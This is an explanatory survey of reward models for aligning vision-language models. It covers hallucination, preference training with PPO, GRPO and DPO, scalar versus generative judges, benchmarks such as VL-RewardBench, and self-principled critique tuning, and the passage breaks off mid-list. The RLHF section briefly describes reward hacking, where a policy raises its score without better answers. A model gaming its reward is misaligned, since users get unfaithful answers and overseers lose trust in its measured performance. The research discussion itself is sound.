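# Generative and Scalar Reward Models for Vision-Language Alignment

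## Preferences, rewards and hallucination in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Once a model can do these tasks, developers usually train it further so that its answers suit people better. They often use a reward model, which is a second model that learns from human choices between answers and then scores what the first model writes. A scalar reward model outputs one number per answer, while a generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often with reasons before the verdict.

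This work is usually called "multimodal", meaning that it involves more than one kind of data. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to music, human motion and 3D objects. Research on reward models is narrower. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training generative reward models, lists four kinds of output to judge: text answers about an image, text answers about a video, images made from a caption, and videos made from a caption. Vision-language alignment is mostly about the text answers. A multimodal preference here is a person's choice between two outputs where images or video are involved, not a statistical distribution with several peaks.

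### From a picture to an answer

Most vision-language models have two main parts: a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of numerical vectors, and a language model, which writes the answer. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023 that much of the early work builds on, a single linear layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, so the picture enters the prompt much like a run of extra words. The language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

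This procedure does not check the answer against the picture. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow which, and that knowledge can outweigh the vectors from the encoder. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model answered "seven", and it produced the same token without the picture. A hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image does not support.

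Ren and colleagues attribute hallucination mostly to the language side of the model. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether particular objects appeared in photographs, and compared its token probabilities with and without the image. The KL divergence between the two distributions (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) was 0.46 when the model answered wrongly and 1.20 when it answered correctly, so the image made more difference when the model was right. They also found that the encoder alone detected whether the object was present with 83% accuracy in the cases that the full model got wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the precision and recall they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of those cases, so always answering "present" would have scored nearly as well.

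Newer models still have the problem. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five model families on edited images, such as a three-legged peacock, which models often say has two legs. When they put sixteen worked examples into the prompt, the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradict expectation and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. Because the examples changed no parameters, the gain suggests that the model could often read the images correctly without them. The examples helped much less where the underlying visual skill was weak, so language habits do not explain all the errors.

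*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this failure in more detail. One of its images shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. When asked to complete a sentence about what the women are playing, some models write "volleyball". In failures of this kind, the four models compared still confirmed that the correct item was in the image 64% to 93% of the time, but they rejected the false alternative (are the women playing volleyball?) only 16% to 30% of the time. They rejected it 53% to 61% of the time in cases where the image had corrected their first guess. Recognising the right answer and ruling out the wrong one seem to be fairly separate skills, and a model that judges answers needs both.

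### One question through the training loop

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended the full preference-training loop from text to images in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One of their example questions is about the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in a photograph, but the motorcycle is parked and nobody is on it.

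The loop starts with the policy, the model that the reward will train, which has already learned to follow instructions from example dialogues. Suppose the policy answers the motorcycle question twice, once with "a man" and once by saying that there is no rider. An annotator then compares both answers with the photograph. Sun and colleagues told their annotators to put honesty first by choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only to break ties, so the annotator picks the second answer. The result is a preference pair, two responses to the same input with one marked as preferred. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 of these choices at a cost of about $3,000.

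Sun and colleagues built their reward model from the instruction-tuned vision-language model, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on the pairs to give the preferred answer the higher number. The next stage needs no further human labels. The policy answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The hope is that thousands of these adjustments will make the policy generally stick to what the image shows.

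Training with the reward partly corrected LLaVA's answers about an image of a parked motorcycle with no rider. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the instruction-tuned version answered that the rider was a man. The version trained with the reward answered that the image did not give enough information and noted that the motorcycle was parked, then discussed at some length what gender the rider might be. This was better than a guess, but it still failed to recognize that there was no rider.

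A weak reward model limits what the loop can do. Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, which they attributed to flaws in the vision-language model it came from. A policy can then raise its score without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. To address this, they gave the reward model extra facts, such as human-written captions of the image, so that its scores didn't depend only on its own interpretation of the image.

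### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning is the most direct use. Sun and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO, which needs an additional model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which much later work has adopted. For each question GRPO samples a group of G answers, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

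Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a cap on the incentive for large changes in any single update. Take four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantages come out at roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

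Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would again give advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO discards the scale of the scores and keeps only their relative spacing within the group, so small, meaningless differences in reward can change the policy as much as real ones. If every answer gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a training recipe that starts with mathematics, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

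Most versions of the loop also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. Training then maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is a reference model (usually the policy as it stood before this stage), and β sets how strongly to hold the two together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, make the related point that a changing policy keeps producing text further from anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

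Some recent recipes drop the penalty, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools. Both give freer exploration as the reason. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when the reward is a check against a known answer, as in *Reasoning Curriculum*, because such a check does not become less accurate as the policy drifts, whereas a learned judge of image descriptions may.

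Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without further training the policy. The policy writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, tried this with eight answers per question on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with images. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, from 35.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o is a much stronger model, so some of this large gain presumably comes from its ability to work out the answers itself.

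A reward model can also produce training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without any reinforcement learning. In the original version people label the pairs, but a reward model can do it instead: sample several answers from the policy, score them, and keep a high-scoring and a low-scoring one as the preferred and rejected response. DPO then minimises

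−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the policy should raise the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. There is no separate KL term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the comparison with the reference model already builds the constraint in. The price of the simplicity is a fixed set of pairs. Pan and colleagues note that DPO does not adapt as the policy's behaviour changes during training, whereas GRPO scores fresh answers at every step.

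### Pair accuracy and the two main benchmarks

Testing a reward model by running the whole loop takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually measure pair accuracy instead. This is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model favours the response that the benchmark marks as better. Random guessing gives 50%. Pair accuracy treats every pair alike and ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, which matters for GRPO. Some judges favour whichever response comes first in the prompt, so both benchmarks below randomise the order.

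| | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,250 | 5,211 |
| Make-up | Hallucination 749; reasoning 318; general instructions 183 | Visual question answering 1,200; reasoning 1,096; safety 1,008; general preference 654; knowledge 630; general correctness 623 |
| Best accuracy at release | 62.5% (average of the three categories) | 72% (all pairs) |

VL-RewardBench is designed to be hard. For the general and hallucination questions, Li and colleagues had four small vision-language models judge pairs from existing preference datasets and kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human checking cut these to 932. The hallucination split comes from three datasets whose labels were made in quite different ways. POVID creates rejected responses by inserting errors into correct image descriptions, RLAIF-V uses an AI system to assess how faithful each response is,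 and RLHF-V uses human choices. The most common error across the tagged pairs, at 59%, is about whether an object is in the image.

Because of this filtering, a score of 60% on VL-RewardBench does not mean that a judge gets four in ten ordinary comparisons wrong. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filter models, gets 19.1% on the hallucination split, far below chance, as one would expect when the questions were selected partly on the basis of its own mistakes. Li and colleagues find that benchmark scores closely track gains in best-of-N selection (correlations of 0.91 and 0.95), but they tested just six judges and measured the gains on MMMU-Pro, which also supplied part of the benchmark's reasoning split.

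*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a broad range of tasks. In one pair, the question is how many directions a car can take when a traffic light turns green. The preferred answer is three, based on the arrows on the sign, and the rejected answer is two. Three expert annotators labelled each of the long answers on general, knowledge and mathematics questions, while the other categories rely on answers from their source datasets. The benchmark has no hallucination category, but perceptual errors count against a response in several of its categories. The public release omits 500 of the safety pairs for licensing reasons.

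Wang and colleagues have since reported higher scores in *MSRL*, where their trained reward model reaches 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and 80.5% on Multimodal RewardBench. The 80.5% is not directly comparable with the original 72%, because *MSRL* averages over regrouped categories. GPT-4o scored 71.5% in the original paper and 74.9% in *MSRL*.

A reward model's score on a benchmark also depends on its training data. A test is in-distribution when its examples come from the same sources and kinds of task as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they do not. *DeepSeekMath* used questions related to two mathematics benchmarks for reinforcement learning, so those two count as in-distribution and every other benchmark as out-of-distribution. The label depends on both the model and the test, and one benchmark can contain both kinds of example. For a reward model trained on RLAIF-V, VL-RewardBench's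 hallucination split contains material similar to the training data, while the exam questions in the reasoning split are mostly unlike it. The overall score combines the two.

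## How a scalar score and a written judgement are produced

The question about the parked motorcycle, from the previous section, works as a test case for both kinds of reward model. Answer A says the rider is "a man", while answer B, which the annotator marked as better, says there is no rider.

### From a hidden state to a number

Developers build a scalar reward model from an ordinary vision-language model. At each position in the text, the ordinary model computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a common starting point). Its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a score head, which turns the list into one number. In the simplest design, the head multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results.

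To score answer B, the model processes the image, the question and the answer as one sequence, and the head computes the score from the final token's hidden state. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning What Matters* that one position is enough because each token can draw on every token before it, so the final state can carry information about the whole sequence. The model scores answer A separately, with the same image and question. Suppose B gets 1.2 and A gets 0.4.

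The head can be tiny. Chen and colleagues count about 3,600 added parameters in Skywork-VL Reward, a scalar model from 2025, or roughly one weight per entry in the hidden state. The layers below the head have to detect the motorcycle and its empty seat, and training usually adjusts most of those layers too.

The training data contain no target scores, only the annotator's choice. Most scalar models connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

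P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A)

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the DPO formula. The difference in the example is 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. So the model gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 69%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

−log σ(r_B − r_A) = −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37

If the annotator had picked A, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the annotator's choice. For the actual choice, B, that strength is 0.31. When the preferred response already scores 4 points higher, the strength is only about 0.02, so such pairs contribute almost nothing to training.

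The same arithmetic gives wrong labels a large effect on training. If the model correctly puts one answer 4 points ahead and the label reverses the order, the push is 0.98, close to the maximum. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) doubled their training set with noisy public preference data, and accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 74.2%. When they corrected or removed doubtful labels first, accuracy stayed at 79.3%.

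### Why a score means nothing on its own

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The constant can also differ between prompts. If x is the image and question and c(x) is any function of them, r(x, y) + c(x) has the same loss as r(x, y) on every pair, because both answers in a pair share the same x.

An answer about a chart that scores 2.0 is therefore not necessarily better than B, which scores 1.2. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the objective constrains relative differences but not absolute scores. Because one network scores all the prompts, the offsets probably aren't random, but the loss doesn't ensure that they are correct. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.8, however, does change the loss, because it raises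 the probability to 0.83.

The missing zero point is often harmless. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so adding the same constant to every answer's score affects neither. The zero point does matter when someone keeps only training examples above a fixed score, or combines the score with another kind of reward.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a design study of scalar reward models, tested a mixture of answer matching and scalar scoring. An answer that matches the known solution gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets σ(r), the sigmoid of its scalar score. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would give rewards of 0.77 and 0.60. Subtracting 3 from every score would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but lower these rewards to 0.14 and 0.07, giving a matching answer a much larger advantage.

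Adding a penalty to the training loss can keep the scores near a fixed point. The *BaseReward* experiments include one, λ(r_preferred + r_rejected)², that pulls the midpoint of each pair of scores towards zero. Accuracy generally declined as λ rose from 0 to 0.1, so the final model omits the penalty. Developers who have absolute ratings can instead train the model to predict them, with squared error as the loss. A score of 7 then means the same thing across prompts, to the extent that the raters used the scale consistently.

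### From a prompt to a verdict

A generative reward model keeps its original last layer. The prompt contains the image, the question, both answers with the labels A and B, and an instruction to name the better one. In the barest version the verdict is simply the next token. Wang and colleagues give the loss in *MSRL* as

−log π(w = l | s)

where s is the whole prompt, w the token that the model produces and l the annotator's label. If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37 once more.

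The last layer computes a raw value, or logit, for each token and then converts the logits to probabilities. The logits for labels A and B are z_A and z_B. If the model puts all its probability on these two labels, then P(B) = σ(z_B − z_A). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores, which explains the match. Unlike r_B, which depends only on answer B, z_B depends on both answers and their order in the prompt.

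With both answers in the prompt, the pairwise judge can focus on where they disagree, which is whether anyone is on the motorcycle. The scalar model has to score B without seeing A. However, scalar scores always form a consistent ranking, while a pairwise judge can prefer B to A, A to C and C to B.

ByteDance uses the label-only design for Seed-1.5-VL, whose judge outputs just "1" or "2". In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues tried this format on a model with no reward training. It averaged 53.1% across the three categories of VL-RewardBench, barely better than guessing, so general skill with images evidently doesn't make a small model a good judge. Supervised training on about 200,000 preference pairs raised the average to 73.1%.

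Generative judges can also score one answer at a time. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) presents UnifiedReward, a single model that gives a pointwise score or a pairwise ranking depending on the instruction. To build training data for DPO, the method first uses pairwise rankings to sort sampled outputs into preferred and rejected lists, then uses pointwise scores to select the best preferred output and the worst rejected one.

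### Writing before deciding

The simplest extension is to have the model write a rationale before its verdict. In the motorcycle example, it might write, "Answer A describes the rider as a man, but the seat is empty, so nothing in the image supports A." The model then predicts the label from both the prompt and this rationale, which makes "B" very likely. R1-Reward, a 7B judge from 2025, puts its reasoning and its choice in separate marked sections so that a program can extract the choice.

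In ordinary supervised training, the loss covers every token of the judgement. If the judgement is 200 tokens long and the verdict is only one of them, a model can get a fairly low loss by imitating the style of good rationales while often picking the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning, covered in the next section, rewards the verdict directly.

In another form, the model writes a critique, and a score head then computes a number from it. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model of this type, MM-RLHF-Reward. Developers get a convenient numeric score and some text to inspect. However, the model must write a critique before each score, and a bad critique can make the score less accurate.

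The judge can also set out criteria before it scores. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to label their training data this way. The model writes its own reference answer, weights six criteria (including accuracy, helpfulness and completeness), analyses each response and scores it from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The total is the weighted sum of these scores. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.4, then B, scoring 10 and 7, gets a total of 8.8, while A, scoring 0 and 5, gets 2.0. A later section covers rubrics, which develop this idea further.

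Chen and colleagues get a version of it without any writing. Their scalar model, VL-MDR, has 21 fixed dimensions such as object location, counting and privacy. From the image and question alone it selects the three most relevant dimensions and gives them weights α that sum to 1. It then scores the answer on each, and the reward is

R = Σ α_k · σ(s_k)

where s_k is the raw score on dimension k. A developer can look up which dimension pulled an answer down, although there is no explanation of why.

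With the same 200,000 training pairs, a version with a single score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the full model, with 21 scores, reached 70.8%. A version with 21 scores but no labels for which answer was better on each dimension reached 68.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without those labels.

### Training on written critiques

*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) is an early example of supervised training for a judge that takes images. A pointwise training example has these parts:

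- an image and a question
- a response from some model
- an evaluation prompt with the standard to apply
- sometimes a reference answer
- a score and a written justification for it

The questions come from eight instruction datasets, ranging from everyday conversation to medical images, and the evaluation prompts come from seven benchmarks that already used a GPT model as the judge. GPT also helped produce the training data, because the aim was an open model that could evaluate as broadly as GPT-4V. For the motorcycle, an example would pair "a man" with a low score and a sentence about the empty seat, and the model would learn to generate both.

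A student trained this way can inherit its teacher's errors. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues object that a teacher can't reliably grade answers to a question it can't answer itself, and they list LLaVA-Critic among the methods that don't give the teacher a correct answer. The objection seems right in general but a little unfair to LLaVA-Critic, since some of its pointwise examples include a reference answer.

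LLaVA-Critic now looks weak on hard pairs, scoring 38.3% on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, which is below chance. Its judgements can still be useful as training data. When Chen and colleagues used it to build preference pairs for DPO, the policy's score on LLaVABench, a test of open-ended conversation about images, rose from 90.3 to 100.3. Pairs from Skywork-VL Reward, which is far more accurate on VL-RewardBench, brought it to 101.9. The gap may be small because sampled answers often differ in obvious ways, and VL-RewardBench deliberately leaves out easy cases.

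*MM-RLHF* argues that a standard scalar model learns only which answer the annotators preferred and ignores their written explanations. MM-RLHF-Reward therefore learns from human critiques. These take a long time to write, and in *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues consider the approach hard to scale. They rebuilt the design with reasoning from GPT-4o and report that the original did slightly better, which they attribute to its human critiques. Their results only partly support this. The original scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench (67.1% to 60.4%) but lower on the VL-RewardBench category average (51.0% to 62.8%). The two versions also used different training data, so it isn't clear that human critiques are worth the extra money.

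*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a text-only study, used language models to write a critique of each answer and trained a scalar reward model that takes the critiques as input. A high-quality critique was worth roughly 40 plain preference pairs. Sun and colleagues paid about 30 cents per human choice, so 40 pairs would cost $12, far more than generating a short critique. The rate may differ for images. The reward model also needs a critique for every answer it scores later, and the cost of generating these offsets some of the saving on annotation.

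### Order, ties and fine distinctions

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect it. With a pairwise judge, developers usually run the comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. If the same answer wins both times, the verdict stands. If the winner changes with the order, the comparison doesn't establish a real preference, and the developer can record a tie or discard the pair.

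R1-Reward shows how much the order of the responses can distort a result. Its published accuracy was 71.9% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. According to Zhang and colleagues in *DT2IT-MRM*, the original evaluation always put the preferred answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. When they reran the evaluation, they got 50.8% and 53.0%. Position bias may not explain the whole drop, because they also found that the model often got stuck in repetitive loops and gave no usable verdict. They were testing a competitor to their own model, but *BaseReward*, which shares an author with R1-Reward, also describes it as highly sensitive to response order. Some comparison tables, including those in *BaseReward* and *MSRL*, still use the older figures.

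The order in which answers are presented can affect a scalar model indirectly, through its training labels. GPT-5.2 may give higher scores to answers in certain positions when it scores several together, so *DT2IT-MRM* also used it to score each answer alone and kept only the pairs on which both methods agreed. This cut the training data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 and raised overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 76.9% to 78.7%.

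The standard Bradley-Terry loss has no label for a tie, and two real-valued scores are almost never identical. Equally good answers therefore get different rewards, and GRPO can then magnify the difference. Chen and colleagues instead use a loss that is zero once the preferred answer's score is at least 0.3 higher, and that penalises the squared gap between the scores when the label is a tie. A gap of 0.8 gives a loss of zero if the higher-scoring answer is labelled better, and 0.64 if the two are labelled equal. In their annotations, ties were fairly common on some criteria, making up 18.3% of comparisons on object location but 0.7% on geometry.

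Generative judges that score from 0 to 10 have the opposite problem, since they have only eleven possible scores and several answers in a group may share one. A pairwise label is coarser still, though its probability restores some detail. Probabilities of 0.69 and 0.95 for B both favour B, but with different confidence. A developer can also sample the judgement repeatedly and use the share of votes, so 11 votes out of 16 for B give a score of about 0.69.

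A scalar head can also make direct comparisons if the comparison is part of its input. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues gave the model two generated images and their caption, and had it score the sentence "Image 1 is better than Image 2" against the opposite claim. They shuffled the images because their order could affect the score. With 50,000 such examples, the model reached 56.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 46.0% when it scored the caption against each image separately.

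### What a judgement costs

A scalar model needs one pass per answer, while a generative model produces its text token by token. Liu and colleagues note that this usually makes the generative model slower. Chen and colleagues measured how long several 7B models took to judge all of VL-RewardBench on a single GPU, averaged over five runs. The last column shows that time divided by the benchmark's 1,250 pairs.

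| Model | Output | GPU-hours | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | Number | 0.216 | 0.62 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Number | 0.273 | 0.79 |
| UnifiedReward | Text | 0.399 | 1.15 |
| LLaVA-Critic | Text | 0.423 | 1.22 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Reasoning, then verdict | 0.518 | 1.49 |

The slowest model takes only 2.4 times as long as the fastest. Every design spends time processing the image, and a scalar model has to process it once for each answer in the pair. MM-RLHF-Reward writes a critique before it scores, yet it took 0.218 GPU-hours, about the same as Skywork-VL Reward, so Chen and colleagues may have run it without the critique.

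The gap widens during reinforcement learning. Scoring eight sampled answers takes eight passes through a scalar model, while a pairwise judge that compares every answer with every other in both orders must produce 8 × 7 = 56 judgements, each with its own rationale. *BaseReward* reports that when R1-Reward was used this way, a substantial part of the training time was spent waiting for rewards.

Repeated sampling uses still more computation to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 judgements per pair and took the majority verdict. On Multimodal RewardBench this raised their 8B model from 80.5% to 81.3% and their 4B model from 73.9% to 74.9%. On VL-RewardBench the gains were 1.6 and 1.4 points.

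These are small gains for 16 times the sampling. If each judgement had an independent 80.5% chance of being right, a majority of 16 would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual accuracy of 81.3% means the model mostly makes the same mistakes on the same pairs, whatever rationale it writes. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't help much when the model consistently misreads an image.

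Running a scalar model again gives the same number, so the nearest equivalent to repeated sampling is to average the scores of different models. In *BaseReward*, the better of two scalar models averaged 81.0% accuracy over three multimodal benchmarks, and averaging the two models' scores for each answer raised this to 82.6%. This requires two passes per answer, and accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell slightly.

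### The best case for a scalar head

*Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) gets strong results from a plain design, a model with a minimal score head. Its developers took public preference data, had GPT-4o judge the pairs again, and filtered out low-quality ones before training. The model gets 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 70.2%. The developers also used its scores to train a policy with mixed preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, and report a clear improvement in the policy's reasoning. Reported results on Multimodal RewardBench differ widely. *DT2IT-MRM* lists the model at 74.4% overall and 91.3% on safety, while *Learning What Matters* lists it at 65.7% and 62.0%, so details of the test setup seem to matter a great deal.

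In the *BaseReward* study of reward-model design, Zhang and colleagues compared scalar and generative models using the same data. Neither type was consistently better, so they chose the scalar design, which they judged simpler and more efficient to use in reinforcement learning. A head with one linear layer averaged 70.3% over the VL-RewardBench categories. Two layers with a SiLU function between them (a smooth non-linear step) averaged 75.6%. Three, four and five layers averaged 70.8%, 68.6% and 72.7%. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the difference is random variation between training runs.

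Dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, to counter a preference for long answers, didn't help. Larger base models did modestly better, averaging 77.9% at 3B parameters, 80.2% at 7B and 81.1% at 32B over three multimodal benchmarks. The choice of data had larger effects, and text-only preference pairs also helped with judging images, especially on safety and mathematics.

The final BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, has a reported accuracy of 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that this figure doesn't match the model's category scores. Weighted by the number of pairs, those scores average about 86.1%. Their model, DT2IT-MRM, reaches 83.5% with 929,000 pairs and a single linear layer as its head. It reaches 82.5% with the same base model as BaseReward, so a more elaborate head doesn't seem essential.

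That 83.5% counts every pair equally, and 60% of the pairs are about hallucination. If the three categories count equally, DT2IT-MRM gets 77.0%. MSRL's 75.9% is also a category average, only about a point lower, and it rises to 77.5% with 16 votes. DT2IT-MRM's training data also include RLAIF-V and POVID, two sources of the benchmark's hallucination pairs. Its developers removed overlapping examples, but the remaining ones are still the same kind of data. The model already scored 79.1% across all pairs before they added any of the public datasets, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on those datasets.

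Large general-purpose models can still be better judges on some tests. Wang and colleagues report 91.1% for Gemini-3-Pro on Multimodal RewardBench with their regrouped categories, and DT2IT-MRM's scores come to 82.8% with the same grouping. DT2IT-MRM's weakest category is coding, at 52.6%, which its developers attribute to a lack of code in the training data. On VL-RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM scores higher, at 77.0% against 73.4% for Gemini-3-Pro.

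Practical tests also favour good scalar models, with some exceptions. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of four answers on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Skywork-VL Reward raised the score from 46.2 to 51.9, and DT2IT-MRM raised it to 56.2. For the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Skywork-VL Reward lowered the score from 57.8 to 54.9, while DT2IT-MRM raised it to 58.7.

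In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3B policy with GRPO and compared their scalar reward with R1-Reward's pairwise judgements. BaseReward was ahead on seven of nine measures and R1-Reward marginally ahead on two, although Zhang and colleagues claim a lead on every benchmark. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, training on BaseReward's score alone lowered the policy's result from 61.8% to 60.9%. Combining that score with exact answer checks raised the result to 64.3%, and this combination was best or joint best on eight of the nine measures.

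## Learning principles from preference labels by reinforcement learning

A preference dataset records which of two answers people preferred, but usually not why. The supervised methods in the previous section therefore collect or generate written critiques for the judge to imitate. Reinforcement learning can train the judge from the label alone. The judge writes its own criteria and reasons, ends with scores or a choice, and receives a reward if the result agrees with the label. Over many pairs, it becomes more likely to write the kinds of criteria and reasons that tend to end in the right verdict. Because the judge is the model being trained, it takes the place of the policy in the earlier description of GRPO.

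### Self-principled critique tuning

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-principled critique tuning (SPCT), a method of this kind that DeepSeek developed for text. DeepSeek built its judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on Google's open language model Gemma-2-27B. The judge reads a question and any number of answers, writes principles for judging the answers, critiques them against those principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

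The method grew out of a small experiment in which Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each test question, then kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct label. On Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversational comparisons, Gemma-2-27B got 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with the filtered ones. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it got 56.1%, 55.8% and 57.3%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with its own principles and gained about 1.6 points with the filtered ones.

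Liu and colleagues conclude that good principles improve judgements but that models don't reliably write good principles without training. The filtered results are probably too favourable, because the filter seems to have used the labels of the test questions. A principle kept because it led to the right verdict on a question can contain a hint about that question's answer.

In earlier methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write the principles in advance. SPCT makes them part of the judge's output:

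principles ~ π(· | question, answers)
critique and scores ~ π(· | question, answers, principles)

The same model π writes the principles and the critique, so the principles can differ between questions, and training can change both together.

Training starts with a supervised stage. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges the answers to each question three times, and Liu and colleagues discard any judgement that doesn't give the labelled best answer the single highest score. They also drop questions as too easy if the model gets them right all three times. For some questions none of the attempts succeed, so they sample further judgements with the correct choice included in the prompt. These hinted judgements sometimes take shortcuts instead of properly critiquing the answers, especially on reasoning tasks. The stage uses 186,000 sampled judgements and about 1.07 million general instruction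 examples.

The reinforcement learning stage uses GRPO on 237,000 examples, with four sampled judgements for each. The reward is

+1 if the labelled best answer scores higher than every other answer
−1 otherwise

The order of the remaining answers doesn't matter. When there is only one answer to a question with a checkable solution, the judge has to output its exact label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Liu and colleagues give no separate reward for following the format, relying instead on a fairly strong KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.08, the highest of the four values they tried. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on particular parts of the benchmarks, such as ordinary chat.

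After reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM-27B averages 69.9% over four text benchmarks, compared with 68.8% after the supervised stage alone. A version that doesn't write principles averages 67.5%, 2.4 points below the full model. A scalar model with the same base and compatible training data averages 68.6%, but it does better on questions with checkable answers, scoring 66.7% to DeepSeek-GRM-27B's 59.8%.

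Adding up the scores from 32 sampled judgements raises the average to 71.0%. Liu and colleagues then train a second reward model to pick out the samples with sound principles and critiques, which raises the average to 72.8%. The labels for that second model only record whether a judgement ranked the right answer first, so a "sound" principle here is one that came before a correct ranking.

### The judge in Generative RLHF-V

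*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends SPCT to questions with images. Its first stage trains a judge, and its second uses the judge's scores to train a policy. The method starts from Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and goes straight to reinforcement learning, relying on the models' existing ability to follow a prompt.

The prompt contains the image, the conversation and two answers. It asks the judge for three things:

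- criteria specific to the question, with a weight for each
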